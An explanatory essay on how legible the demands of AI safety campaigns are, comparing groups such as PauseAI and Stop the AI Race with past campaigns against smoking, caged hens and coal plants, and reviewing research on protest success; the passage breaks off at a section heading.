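# Clear and Unclear Demands in AI Safety Campaigning

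## What makes a campaign demand clear?

A campaign demand, which organisers also call an "ask", is what a campaign asks a particular person or body to do. "No smoking in bars" is a clear demand because a city council can grant it with one vote, and anyone who walks into a bar the following month can tell whether the ban took hold. "Make AI safe" is also short and easy to understand, but no vote could grant it. It doesn't specify whether a government, a company or an engineer should act, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what safety would require, and both sides could never agree that the demand had been met.

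AI campaigners have not settled on a single demand. Some want a pause in development or an outright ban. Others want limits on computing power, mandatory testing, transparency rules, or a legal duty on developers to pay for harm. Organisers' handbooks favour plain, specific requests, but testing whether that advice works requires a stricter definition of "plain" than the everyday one.

The *target* of a demand is the person or body that the campaign wants to grant it and that has the power to do so. LibreTexts' *Choosing an Issue*, an open teaching text, describes the target as "one specific person who can give members what they want". Texas Politics Project's *A Guide to Developing Group Strategy for an Issue Campaign* adds secondary targets, people who cannot grant the demand themselves but have power over someone who can. For a smoking ordinance, the primary targets are the council members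 who vote, and a party leader whose endorsement they need is a secondary target.

### Four tests

A demand is *legible* if a stranger can understand it from one sentence and can see whether the target has granted or refused it. Four tests help in applying this definition.

1. A campaigner can state the demand in one sentence. Both examples pass.
2. The demand identifies who must act, and that party is able to act. Strictly, "no smoking in bars" names nobody, but in any given town people know which council or legislature writes the rule. "Make AI safe" has no such default addressee.
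3. An outsider can see whether the target granted it. An ordinance is a public document, and so, in effect, is an ashtray on the bar. A company that announced its AI was now safe would leave outsiders with only the announcement.
4. Both sides agree on what the demand covers. Even the bar rule needs some work here, since patios, private clubs and e-cigarettes all raise questions, but a drafter can answer each in a line. "Safe" might mean accurate, unbiased, hard to misuse or under human control, and a developer could succeed at one of these while failing at the rest.

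Much of this is a tidier version of advice that organisers already give one another. OFA's *Checklist for choosing an issue* (2019) is a handout from the American advocacy group that grew out of Barack Obama's campaigns. Four of its nine questions concern clarity: whether the issue has a clear end goal, a clear decision maker and a clear time frame, and whether people can easily understand it. In M+R Strategic Services' *Choosing a Policy Advocacy Goal*, campaigners score each option from 1 to 3 on criteria that include a specific policy goal and an individual or institution able to make the change. The time frame has no separate test above but belongs with the third, because without a date a target can say "we are working on it" for years without anyone being able to call that a refusal.

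OFA adapted its handout's list from *Organizing for Social Change*, the manual of an organisers' training school called the Midwest Academy. Texas Politics Project cites the same manual, so the agreement between the two handouts reflects one school's influence. Neither handout gives evidence that clear demands win more often. A demand could also pass all four tests and still be a poor choice, because clarity is a minor part of the advice. Only three of the sixteen questions that Texas Politics Project poses about an issue concern clarity. Most of the others are about whether people feel the problem widely and deeply, whether the campaign can win, and what the fight would do for the organisation.

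### The worries about AI, and the groups

People worry about AI for different reasons. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article from the protest researchers at Social Change Lab, covers lost jobs, biased algorithms, surveillance, and the possibility that superintelligent AI could escape human control. "AI safety" usually refers to that last worry. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whether anyone could control such a system depends on alignment, which the journalist Akshita Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes as making sure that a system's actions stay consistent with human goals, values and intentions. Singh notes that testing can expose alignment failures but cannot prove that none remain.

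Some of the people voicing this worry build the systems. One insider quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) thought that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The diagnosis is in dispute, even within Meta. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control over AI that improves itself. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had earlier told the *New York Times* that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values".

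Two technical terms recur in the demands. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, using large amounts of data. Campaigners and lawmakers like training compute because it is a plain count that a developer can estimate before the model exists. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take more than 300 years on a chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, or about twelve days on ten thousand such chips running at full speed.

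Five groups appear most often in the campaigning:

- PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023 with branches in Britain and the United States, wants a pause, meaning a temporary halt to training more capable frontier models.
- Stop the AI Race, led by the activist and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, marches on AI companies' offices with one demand, addressed to their chief executives.
- ControlAI campaigns for countries to coordinate so that nobody, anywhere, creates superintelligent AI.
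- The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, organised the 2023 open letter for a pause and a later statement against superintelligence. Its 2026 campaign for AI regulation, which it announced in Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026), has the name Protect What's Human.
- Irreplaceable, an American group that promises to win "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", organised the Freeze AI Now walkouts of October 2026. It launched that August with veterans of climate groups, and Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile account, ties it to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit.

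The scope test is hard to apply to any of these demands because the meanings of their terms keep shifting. On 21 November 2026, hundreds of people marched through London behind PauseAI's British branch. *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) records a placard reading "Just don't build AGI", or artificial general intelligence. OpenAI, according to Axios, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. A marcher quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* took it to mean roughly human level. Two months before the march, when OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, some of the company's leaders and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia were already talking openly about AGI's arrival. The placard alone doesn't give enough information to tell whether AGI had already been built,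 and so whether the demand could still be met.

A campaign can make a demand clearer by stating a threshold. PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which it defined as models with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. The parameter and compute thresholds make the demand's scope clear. The capability criterion is less clear because it requires predicting what a model will be able to do before it exists, and a developer and a campaigner could easily make different predictions.

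Whether the target *can* act is also less simple for AI than for bars. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 people working at frontier AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to help build ways of slowing AI development. They conceded that no company or country would slow down alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the response of Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Both sides are partly right, because a chief executive can halt their own company's training run but not a rival's. To address this, Stop the AI Race asks the head of each major company to commit publicly to pausing if every other major company credibly does the same, which a chief executive has the authority to do. Outsiders could see the commitment, but it would be much harder for them to see whether the companies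 kept it.

### Legibility is not leverage

A demand can pass every test of legibility and still change very little. *Leverage* is how much granting the demand would reduce the harm the campaign targets, and it has to be judged separately.

The Freeze AI Now walkouts supply a case of high legibility and low leverage. In Denver one organiser, John Henry Williams, called for a statewide moratorium, a legal suspension, aimed at data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* has him directing the call at legislators. A legislature can pass a moratorium, and anyone can see whether construction crews are at work. For a campaigner whose fear is losing control of superintelligence, though, the gain would be slight, because a company could build in another state and train the same model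 there. Someone worried about the local environment would get far more out of it. A demand has leverage over a particular harm, and two people at the same rally can reasonably rate the same demand high and low. (Williams also wanted action from the governor, the mayor and the city council, and held his rally outside the Public Utilities Commission, so his version was a little blurry about its target too.)

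By contrast, the long-term aim of Humans in Control (2026), another American group that campaigns for AI safeguards, is a "verifiable international agreement to not build AI we cannot control". If states signed and kept such an agreement, it would remove the central worry almost by definition. But the phrase does not specify which states must sign or what an inspector would look for. It also depends on what "control" means, and if testing cannot prove that a system has no serious safety problems, no test will separate controllable from uncontrollable AI to everyone's satisfaction. The group calls this aim its "north star" and does not present it as something a named official could grant next year. A campaign gets into trouble when it presents such an aim as its demand. The Texas Politics Project guide keeps long-term aims apart from nearer ones by dividing goals into long-term objectives,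 medium-term objectives (with the prompt "What is winning?") and short-term steps.

Campaigners can be tempted to give up leverage for a demand that is easy to accept. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence*, a response to the insiders' letter, says its writer long recommended that governments "build a pause button" but abandoned the idea as inadequate, since its main appeal was "how unobjectionable it was". That seems right, up to a point, because a government could fund the tool for years without ever using it to pause. The counter-argument is that no company will stop without some way to check on its rivals, which would give the button more leverage than it appears to have.

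A demand can also lose leverage while its wording stays the same. PauseAI expects better hardware and training methods to keep cutting the cost of training, until someone might train a potentially superintelligent system for a few thousand dollars. Better methods let a developer reach a given capability with fewer operations, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would stay just as clear while increasingly dangerous models fell below it.

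### Agreeing on the problem, splitting on the remedy

A demand proposes a remedy, and people who share a complaint may not agree on the remedy. The sociologists Robert Benford and David Snow gave this distinction its standard form in 1988. Their later survey, *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), divides a movement's efforts to persuade into three tasks. *Diagnostic framing* identifies a problem and who or what is to blame for it, *prognostic framing* proposes a solution and a plan for reaching it, and *motivational framing* gives people a reason to take part. A campaign demand is the most exact part of prognostic framing.

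Benford and Snow report that remedies are one of the main ways organisations within a single movement differ. In their example, the American movement against the death penalty, one wing of abolitionists wanted to end capital punishment altogether, while another of litigators fought to save their clients one at a time. By the standards above, the litigators' demand was more legible, because a named court either stays a named execution or does not, but the abolitionists' demand had more leverage.

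Such splits arise partly because campaigners often agree on the problem but not on who or what is to blame for it. In the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, peace groups all feared nuclear war but fought bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated international order, or one or both superpowers. Each answer suggests a different target. Benford and Snow think the choice of cause tends to narrow the remedies that seem reasonable, though they say this still needs evidence. Even agreement about blame may not settle the target. In one survey, Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

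AI marches can also bring together groups with different demands. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of several AI companies, and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told them that despite their different concerns "we've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI wants a halt to frontier development, while its partner in organising the march, Pull the Plug, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary residents would decide how AI should develop. A government could grant the assemblies without this leading to a pause.

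Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI's American branch, told Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group welcomes people who worry about AI for any number of reasons, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions.

A clear remedy may also help with motivation. Benford found that nuclear activists who stressed the severity and urgency of the danger came to feel less able to do anything about it, and relied on a sense of duty to keep going. By contrast, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, describes joining the group's San Francisco march in July because it had an objective that the companies could conceivably meet. Sloan would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. This is one person's account, and not everyone at the march had the same objective. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) shows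 signs reading "Stop slop" and "It's not too late to regulate", and no chief executive could satisfy either demand by promising to pause.

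## How did simple demands work for smoke-free bars, cage-free eggs and coal plants?

The campaigns for smoke-free bars, cage-free eggs and the closure of coal plants are often treated as models of the plain demand. In each, campaigners found targets who could grant the demand, and outsiders could check what happened afterwards. But each campaign also had advantages besides simplicity. People remember these three largely because they won, so they are a poor sample for judging how often plain demands succeed.

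### Smoke-free bars

In the early 1970s, even the boldest activists in California wanted only separate sections for non-smokers, not a ban. According to *Tobacco War* (Glantz and Balbach, 2000), the American Heart Association was then handing out ashtrays and cigarettes at its board meetings. The book tells the history from the campaigners' side, since Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, took part in much of what it covers.

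A local group, GASP (Group Against Smoking Pollution), wanted a state law but saw little chance of getting one right away, so it went to Berkeley's city council. It proposed an ordinance to restrict smoking in indoor public places and require separate sections in restaurants. The council took up the proposal in April 1976 and passed it 9–0 a year later. Peter Hanauer, one of the group's leaders, concluded that tobacco lobbyists could not beat local people who were the council members' friends and neighbours. He and his allies tried to get a state law requiring non-smoking sections in restaurants in 1978, but lost.

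Smoke-free air was one of several goals in tobacco campaigning. Health charities at the time mostly treated smoking as a medical problem and told smokers to quit. Other campaigners focused on taxes and advertising. By the start of 1998, forty-one states had sued the tobacco companies. The lawsuits led to a proposed national settlement in 1997, which Congress did not enact, and a final settlement in late 1998. *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025), a Pan American Health Organization release, lists the six measures that the World Health Organization still promotes as a package: monitoring tobacco use, smoke-free laws, help with quitting, health warnings, advertising bans and higher taxes.

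California's big early fall in smoking came from other parts of that list. In 1988 voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the tobacco tax by 25 cents a pack and put a fifth of the money into a tobacco control programme, including advertisements that attacked the industry directly. The share of adults who smoked fell from 26.8% in 1987 to 22.2% in 1990, eight years before the statewide bar rule. John Pierce, who ran the state's tobacco survey, credited the tax, the education and above all the media campaign. Proposition 99 also created a network of local advocates, and by 1994 one or two Californian communities a week were passing tobacco ordinances. So the simple demand spread so quickly partly because of a tax with a fairly complicated spending formula.

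The tobacco industry feared the demand for smoke-free air because it protected people who had not chosen the risk. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, told the Tobacco Institute, the industry's political arm, that the industry could survive health warnings and the loss of television advertising because those affected only smokers. Roper called harm to non-smokers "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry". Campaigners could have made the same argument for a much more complicated law, so the industry's fear had little to do with the demand's simplicity.

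California's ban on smoking in bars, which people now remember as a model demand, came from the fallback clause of a compromise. In December 1992 Terry Friedman, a member of the state assembly, introduced AB 13, a bill to end smoking in enclosed workplaces. In 1993 he accepted an exemption for bars to get it through a senate committee. Under a later compromise, bars could allow smoking until January 1997, and after that only if they met a ventilation standard that regulators had yet to write. If no standard existed by then, smoking in bars would end. The governor signed the bill in July 1994. The legislature postponed the bar deadline once, and the ban took effect on 1 January 1998. The Los Angeles Times (1997) put the number of bars at 35,596, more than 30,000 of which also served meals.

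A demand that fits in one sentence is also easy to imitate in a misleading way. While AB 13 was moving through the legislature, the cigarette maker Philip Morris organised a rival ballot measure, Proposition 188, through a group called Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. Its mailings offered "a single, tough, uniform statewide law" in place of 270 local ones. The text opened with broad prohibitions, put even broader exceptions near the end in technical language, and cancelled local tobacco ordinances on the last line of page nine. Proposition 188 was as easy to state as AB 13, and voters could discover the difference in scope only by reading to the end. A Field Institute poll in July 1994 had it ahead by 52% to 38%, but it lost in November after health groups had campaigned on who was paying for it.

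The serious objection to AB 13 within the movement was that a single state law would win too little for what it gave up. The bill took away the power of cities and counties to set their own workplace smoking rules (preemption). Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, a campaign group that spoke for many local activists, preferred to fight town by town because each fight taught the public about second-hand smoke and built support for enforcement. The group also feared that the tobacco industry would weaken the ban but keep the preemption. Glantz opposed the state law too, because he doubted that the legislature would stand up to the tobacco companies.

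The state branches of the big health charities replied that preemption did no harm, because no local rule could be stricter than a total ban, and that some parts of the state would otherwise wait years for protection. The first argument became weaker once the ban was no longer total, although Friedman had worded the exemptions so that towns could still regulate the exempt places. Things turned out well for the charities. In August 1998 an appeal court ruled that state law did not stop localities from regulating smoking. Glantz himself had walked into a bar at Stinson Beach on the first day of the ban, expecting smoke, and found the smokers standing outside.

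Tobacco executives also disagreed about how much the demand mattered. Tim Hyde of R.J. Reynolds thought the real problem was the Proposition 99 money, and suspected that campaigners who weren't busy with ordinances "would be up to worse activities". Ellen Merlo of Philip Morris thought that losing the four largest cities would set a very dangerous precedent, and her company later spent millions trying to reverse the laws. Hyde's memo is some evidence that smoke-free air was the smaller demand, but Philip Morris, which had more at stake, evidently didn't consider it small.

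Anyone in a bar can see whether people are smoking, but measuring compliance across a county took a lot of work. For *Long term compliance with California's Smoke-Free Workplace Law among bars and restaurants* (Weber, Bagwell and colleagues, 2003), health inspectors made unannounced visits to a random sample of venues in Los Angeles County on one weekend each summer. A venue passed if the inspectors saw nobody smoking, even if the room smelled of smoke. Local agencies enforced the law with fines of $100 for a first violation and up to $500 for a third within a year, after which the state's workplace safety agency could levy up to $70,000.

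| What inspectors saw | Freestanding bars, 1998 | Freestanding bars, 2002 | Bars in restaurants, 1998 | Bars in restaurants, 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No customers smoking | 45.7% | 75.8% | 92.2% | 98.5% |
| No staff smoking | 86.2% | 94.7% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Ashtrays present | 63.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% | 2.2% |

About six months into the ban, customers were still smoking in more than half of the freestanding bars. The inspectors stopped at 10 pm, which might have made compliance look better than it was, though a San Francisco survey that ran until midnight found no difference by hour. A hundred days into the ban, the Los Angeles Times (1998) had reported that the law appeared to be working, because people had complained about fewer than 5% of the 8,200 places it covered in the county. The inspectors' figures for that summer imply that people were smoking in closer to one in six. Complaints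 presumably understated the problem because people who drink in smoky bars don't report them very often.

Asking owners whether they complied would not have worked either. *Implementation of a workplace smoking ban in bars* (Montini and Bero, 2008) reports interviews with 28 owners, who described themselves as complying if they had made any effort at all. One allowed smoking only in the poolroom. Another ran a bar with two former employees and reasoned that a law to protect employees could not apply because the bar had none. Owners were more likely to comply if it was cheap (because they already had a patio, for example), if enforcement was consistent, and if competing bars were complying too. Stop the AI Race includes that last condition in its demand that chief executives pause if their rivals do.

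Other governments copied the rule quickly. Montini and Bero counted 19 American states and 16 nations and territories that had outlawed smoking in bars after California, including Ireland, whose ban began in 2004. Compliance came more easily in some places. *Indicators to Measure Success of Smoke-free Policies* reports that the share of New York State's restaurants, bars and bowling venues where observers saw no smoking rose from 31% to 93% within a month after the state's law took effect. By the WHO's 2025 count, 79 countries with a third of the world's people had comprehensive smoke-free laws.

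The spread of smoke-free laws has slowed in the United States. American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *Media Inquiries* counts 28 states and 1,228 cities and counties with fully smoke-free workplaces, restaurants and bars as of July 2026, but American Lung Association's *Smokefree Air Laws* reports that no state has passed a comprehensive law in the past 11 years. American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *Smokefree Air Is Still A Dream For Many Nonsmokers* reports that 37.2% of Americans lived in places without a strong smoke-free workplace law in January 2026. Legislators in the remaining 22 states know what campaigners want but have not granted it.

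Simplicity probably helped smoke-free laws most by making them easy to copy. One town's ordinance could serve as a draft for the next, and a visitor could see the result without reading the law. The strictest version also made milder ones look reasonable. Glantz told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1998 that people abroad were saying that if California could make bars smoke-free, they should at least be able to do the same for workplaces.

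### Cage-free eggs

Animal welfare campaigners asked each food company to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a stated date. A company can grant that demand without waiting for a legislature.

Campaigners collected pledges in large numbers from 2015 on. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups, tracks them and publishes a yearly count of those that have fallen due:

- Ethical Marketing News' *88% of corporate cage-free commitments have been fulfilled* covers the pledges with deadlines of 2021 or earlier, 982 out of more than 2,300.
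- The Open Wing Alliance (2023) put the figure at 89% for 2022 deadlines, when companies had made almost 2,500 pledges in all.
- Sarfas, in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, gives the latest result, for deadlines of 2024 or earlier. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* puts the number of companies behind it at 1,147.

Those are very high rates for voluntary promises, but the 92% leaves out every pledge with a deadline after 2024. It also counts companies, not hens, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, so it would overstate progress if the biggest egg buyers were the slowest to change. The share of hens outside cages better measures what happened to the animals. In the United States, that share was about 5% in 2015, according to a commenter on *Cage-free in the US*, and 45.7% in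 August 2025, according to Food Processing. BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026), a digest of a later report, gives 48%. Worldwide, the share was a little over 11% when the 2021 deadlines fell due.

Even in the United States, the pledges alone don't explain the rise. *Tactics In Practice*, by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, cautions that a surge in pledges doesn't prove that pressure on companies caused it. Laws changed too. The European Union banned the barren "battery" cage from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" ones. Ten American states have banned such cages, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both. A company that sells eggs in a state with a ban has to change suppliers there whatever it has promised. The pledges may in turn have made the laws easier to pass, since a company that has already paid to switch has less reason to oppose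 a rule that binds its competitors. Nobody can tell from the pledge counts how much of the rise came from the pledges and how much from the laws.

Simplicity seems to have mattered most after the promise. A supplier either keeps its hens in cages or doesn't, so a campaigner with a list of companies and dates can work out whom to chase next. BriefGlance's digest describes the 2026 report as doing roughly this, separating food service companies that publish their progress from those that don't. (Campaigners still depend a good deal on what companies report about themselves, and the bar owners who counted the poolroom as compliance are a warning about that.)

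Not everyone in the movement liked the demand. One participant in the *Cage-free in the US* discussion remembers that animal advocacy "wasn't too excited about cage-free work" at the start, and that money for it would have been hard to find without a few sympathetic funders. Hens in barns are still farmed, so advocates who want to end animal farming could see the pledge as a way of making eggs respectable. Campaigners can answer that close to half of a very large national flock has moved out of cages in about ten years. That persuades people who judge a demand by how much suffering it removes, but not those who object to farming hens at all and so saw the demand as low leverage from the start.

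### The Better Chicken Commitment

The same movement then tried a bigger demand, the Better Chicken Commitment, which began in 2016 and bundles several changes for chickens raised for meat. According to Faunalytics' *Major Food Companies Still Supporting Cruel Chicken Industry Practices*, signatories promise to use healthier, slower-growing breeds, give birds more space and more things to do, and replace live shackling at slaughter with gas stunning. Audits are meant to check the results. Most American signatories promised to finish by 2024, and European ones by 2026.

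More than 410 companies signed the commitment in Europe, but few have met all its criteria. *ChickenTrack*, a yearly report from the charity Compassion in World Farming, follows the most important signatories. Ingredients Network's *Animal welfare standards remain a worry as chicken commitments wane* (2025) reports *ChickenTrack*'s finding that very few of 93 companies would meet all the criteria by 2026. The next edition assessed 107 companies, whose decisions could affect 794 million chickens a year. Retail Insight Network reports that 163 million of those birds, about a fifth, were benefiting from some improvement, which is a much looser standard than meeting the commitment. Thirty-one of the 107 companies reported no progress, according to Poultry World's *European ChickenTrack 2025*.

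Eight businesses, with 18 well-known chains between them, then abandoned the Better Chicken Commitment for an industry framework that allows fast-growing breeds (Ellichipuram, 2026, *KFC, Nando's and other chains withdraw from UK chicken welfare pledge*). Campaigners had already offered them more time, and an open letter quoted in Public Sector Catering's *NGOs call out companies backtracking Better Chicken Commitments* urged them to use the extensions and return. The Humane League UK's *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum* admits that campaigners knew progress on breed had been minimal, but describes the withdrawal as a much firmer rejection than any before it.

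The simple demand did much better, with a 92% fulfilment rate, and in both cases the same movement used public pledges with dates on the same sort of target. But the comparison isn't a fair test of simplicity, mainly because the two demands differ in cost. A bird that grows more slowly needs more feed and more days in the barn to produce the same amount of meat. The companies that left cited supply pressures and carbon emissions, though The Humane League UK disputes many of their claims. The National Restaurant Association, the American trade body, blames the pandemic for missed deadlines and also argues that the commitment has fundamental flaws. Egg buyers also had cage laws pushing them in the same direction as their pledges.

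The best evidence that simplicity isn't the whole explanation is that companies made much more progress on one demand in the bundle than on another. In Britain, the average score for space rose from 38% to 68% in a single year. Sainsbury's, a supermarket, set a maximum of 30 kg of bird per square metre in 2023, and seven others followed, so eight of the twelve major retailers now apply that limit to all their fresh chicken. Over the same period, companies made little progress on switching breeds. They had promised both changes in the same document, so bundling can't explain the difference. "Stop using fast-growing breeds" is about as clear as "stop using cages", since it fits in a sentence, the company can grant it, and an auditor can check which breed is in the barn. A campaign for that alone might well have failed too.

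Bundling the demands probably still did some damage. A company kept its pledge only if it met every criterion for every chicken, so a supermarket that gave its birds more space but kept the old breed was still in default and got little credit for the extra space. When the eight businesses decided they could not accept the slower-growing breeds, they abandoned the whole pledge. They might have kept separate pledges on space and slaughter. But if the demands had been separate, campaigners might never have got a pledge on breed at all, and Compassion in World Farming warns that the other improvements cannot deliver their full benefit without a change of breed.

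### Coal plants

The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, states the aim of its Beyond Coal campaign plainly in *We're Moving Beyond Coal and Gas*: "We want to close all US coal plants." No single official or company could grant that. The demand was workable because it broke up into several hundred smaller ones, each about a plant with an address, an owner and a regulator. Today's fights over data centres break up in much the same way.

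The exact target therefore changed from plant to plant. In Ohio it was a utility, Dayton Power & Light. According to Sierra Club's *Milestone 250th and 251st American Coal Plants Announce Retirement* (2017), the utility and its co-owners agreed to retire the Killen and Stuart plants by June 2018, after months of talks with interested parties. The Arkansas utility regulator approved the retirement of the Dolet Hills power station, which the Sierra Club (2020) counted as its 300th retirement, in a settlement with the owner.

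The count of retired coal plants became a campaigning tool. About 530 plants were running when the campaign began in 2010. International Coal News reported an early tally of 158 retirements and gave 2030 as the date for moving the country off coal altogether. By 2024 the count had reached 385, according to Sierra Club's *Major power milestone* (2024). Each milestone became a press release with a specific claim that a reporter could check.

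But the Sierra Club's tally includes plants whose owners have only committed to retiring them. Owners can change their minds, so a campaign may have to fight again over a plant it has already counted as a win. Energy Central's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025* reports federal figures showing that operators planned to retire 8.5 gigawatts of coal capacity that year but retired only 2.6, the least in 15 years and down from 13.7 in 2022. They delayed the retirement of 4.8 gigawatts and cancelled that of another 1.1. Federal emergency orders kept 3.2 gigawatts open at five plants.

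Cheap natural gas is the other big explanation for the closures. The owners of Killen and Stuart said the plants were closing because they were not economically viable. The Sierra Club (2012) reported that by September 2012 coal's share of American electricity had fallen from 50% to 38% in under five years. The campaign was only about two years old by then, so the larger part of that early drop probably came from utilities switching to cheap gas. The Sierra Club doesn't claim sole credit, and its *Beyond Coal* refers to grassroots pressure "combined with economic realities".

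The two causes also interacted, which makes their effects hard to separate. A plant that loses money can stay open for years if its owner can recover the cost from customers and nobody objects. Campaigners at the regulator's hearings force the owner to defend that cost in public, which can lead to a settlement that sets a closing date. So Beyond Coal probably made many uneconomic plants close earlier than they would have, and some marginal ones close that would otherwise have stayed open. The Sierra Club's 2024 release links the 385 retirements to more than 54,000 lives saved and $25 billion in lower health costs. Those figures cover all the closures, so the campaign's share would be smaller by the number of plants that cheap gas would have shut anyway.

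Cheap gas is also why an environmentalist might call the demand too small. A utility could meet the Sierra Club's demand in full by replacing a coal plant with a gas plant, and still emit carbon dioxide for decades. The case for starting with coal is that people living near a plant breathe cleaner air as soon as it shuts, and campaigners can still fight gas afterwards. The Sierra Club has since added stopping all new gas infrastructure to its goals, which suggests that it came to see the coal demand as incomplete.

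The gas goal is nearly as clear as the old one, because a pipeline either gets its permit or doesn't. The campaign's other new goal is to replace coal and gas with clean energy that will "restore frontline communities", meaning the places that have lived with the pollution. This covers more of what the campaign's supporters care about, but no plant owner or state commission has the power to grant it, and an outsider would struggle to tell when a community had been restored.

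## Do studies find that protests with clear demands succeed more?

Studies broadly find that protests with clear demands succeed more, but the measured effects are modest, and no study tests demands that are legible in the full sense. Remembered victories like smoke-free bars can't settle the question either, because relying on them means choosing cases by their outcome and then looking for the cause, which social scientists call selection on the dependent variable. *Movement Emergence and Success* attributes this problem to a heavy reliance on case studies of single major movements. A fair test also needs to include failed campaigns, even ones that hardly anybody remembers.

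### Gamson's 53 groups

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson took a random sample of 53 American groups from the hundreds that had campaigned between 1800 and 1945. He coded success in two parts, as Giugni explains in *The outcomes of social movements* (1994). A group won *acceptance* if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, and *new advantages* if those people gained something during the challenge or in its aftermath. Winning both counted as a full response, and winning neither counted as collapse. An opponent could also accept the group and concede nothing (co-optation), or concede the advantages while still refusing to deal with the group (preemption).

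*What Works?* (Fuller 2005), a review of research on nonviolent action, reports that 49% of groups won most or all of the advantages they sought. Groups with a single-issue demand did better than groups with several, though Giugni gives only the direction of that difference, not its size. Having a single issue is also a loose proxy for having a clear demand. A society can be devoted only to ending poverty without asking for anything an official could grant, and a union can make six contract demands that are all precise.

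The clarity of a demand also affects how researchers code a protest's success. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a textbook chapter, notes that it is hard to say whether a movement has succeeded when its goal is something like "the liberation of women". A precise demand makes the judgment easier, but not always fairer. The Townsend Movement, which began in 1934, wanted the American government to pay $200 a month to everyone aged sixty or older, funded by a sales tax. The government never did, but the movement influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave older people financial help and medical care. A researcher would record a failure if the test were whether the movement got its demand, but might record a success if the test were whether older people gained new advantages.

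Gamson published his full dataset, so other researchers could reanalyze it. Critics often complained that his tables covered only one factor at a time. If single-issue groups also tended to have modest aims, such a table can't show which of the two helped. Critics also objected to the small number of cases and the large share of trade unions, which usually face an employer with the power to settle.

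Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, weighed several factors together. Groups that threatened to replace or destroy an established group usually failed, and groups with many strong alliances did better than groups fighting alone. Giugni ranks the factors that mattered in their analysis, starting with the most important:

1. a goal other than displacing the opponent
2. the number of alliances
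3. freedom from factional splits
4. specific and limited goals
5. willingness to use sanctions

So clarity does appear, but in fourth place and tied to modesty. A demand can be clear without being modest. According to Fuller, American labour groups that sought concessions from employers had some success, while early groups that wanted workers to take over companies and run them did not, though their demand was also clear. Groups that want to overthrow something also tend to have opinions about many other things, so part of Gamson's single-issue result may come from ambition. To that extent, a narrow programme helped mainly because the opponent could accept it, rather than because it was easy to understand.

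In 1980, Jack Goldstone objected to Gamson's measures of success and choice of groups, reanalysed the data, and found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether it succeeded. Using a model that treats the timing of success as partly random, he found that they didn't affect the timing either. He thought broad national crises mattered far more. Gamson had also found that political crises had some effect, so the two differed partly over degree. Gamson replied the same year, as did Foley and Steedly, and Goldstone responded. Giugni describes the dispute as mostly about method.

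Two other reanalyses support Gamson's general view that a group's own choices affect its success. Mirowsky and Ross concluded in 1981 that factors under the protesters' control, above all their beliefs and goals, mattered more than outside support or the wider situation. In 1992 Frey and colleagues analysed three versions of the sample: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's suggested changes, and one with their own. Their results again suggested that displacement goals and factional splits hurt a group's chances. But Giugni doesn't report the number of issues among the factors in either study, so the result closest to the question of clear demands is supported only by Steedly and Foley, and only in part.

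Snow and Cress (2000) made a much smaller comparison, of 15 campaigns by homeless people's organisations in eight American cities. According to Fuller, every successful organisation had a clear account of the problem, its cause and what would fix it. This comes closer to legibility than counting issues does. But with so few campaigns, a trait that all the successful organisations share could be necessary without being enough. Local politics also mattered a lot. Disruptive tactics worked for organisations with allies on the city council, and gentler ones worked in cities that already had an agency for homelessness.

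### Focused protests and the attention of Congress

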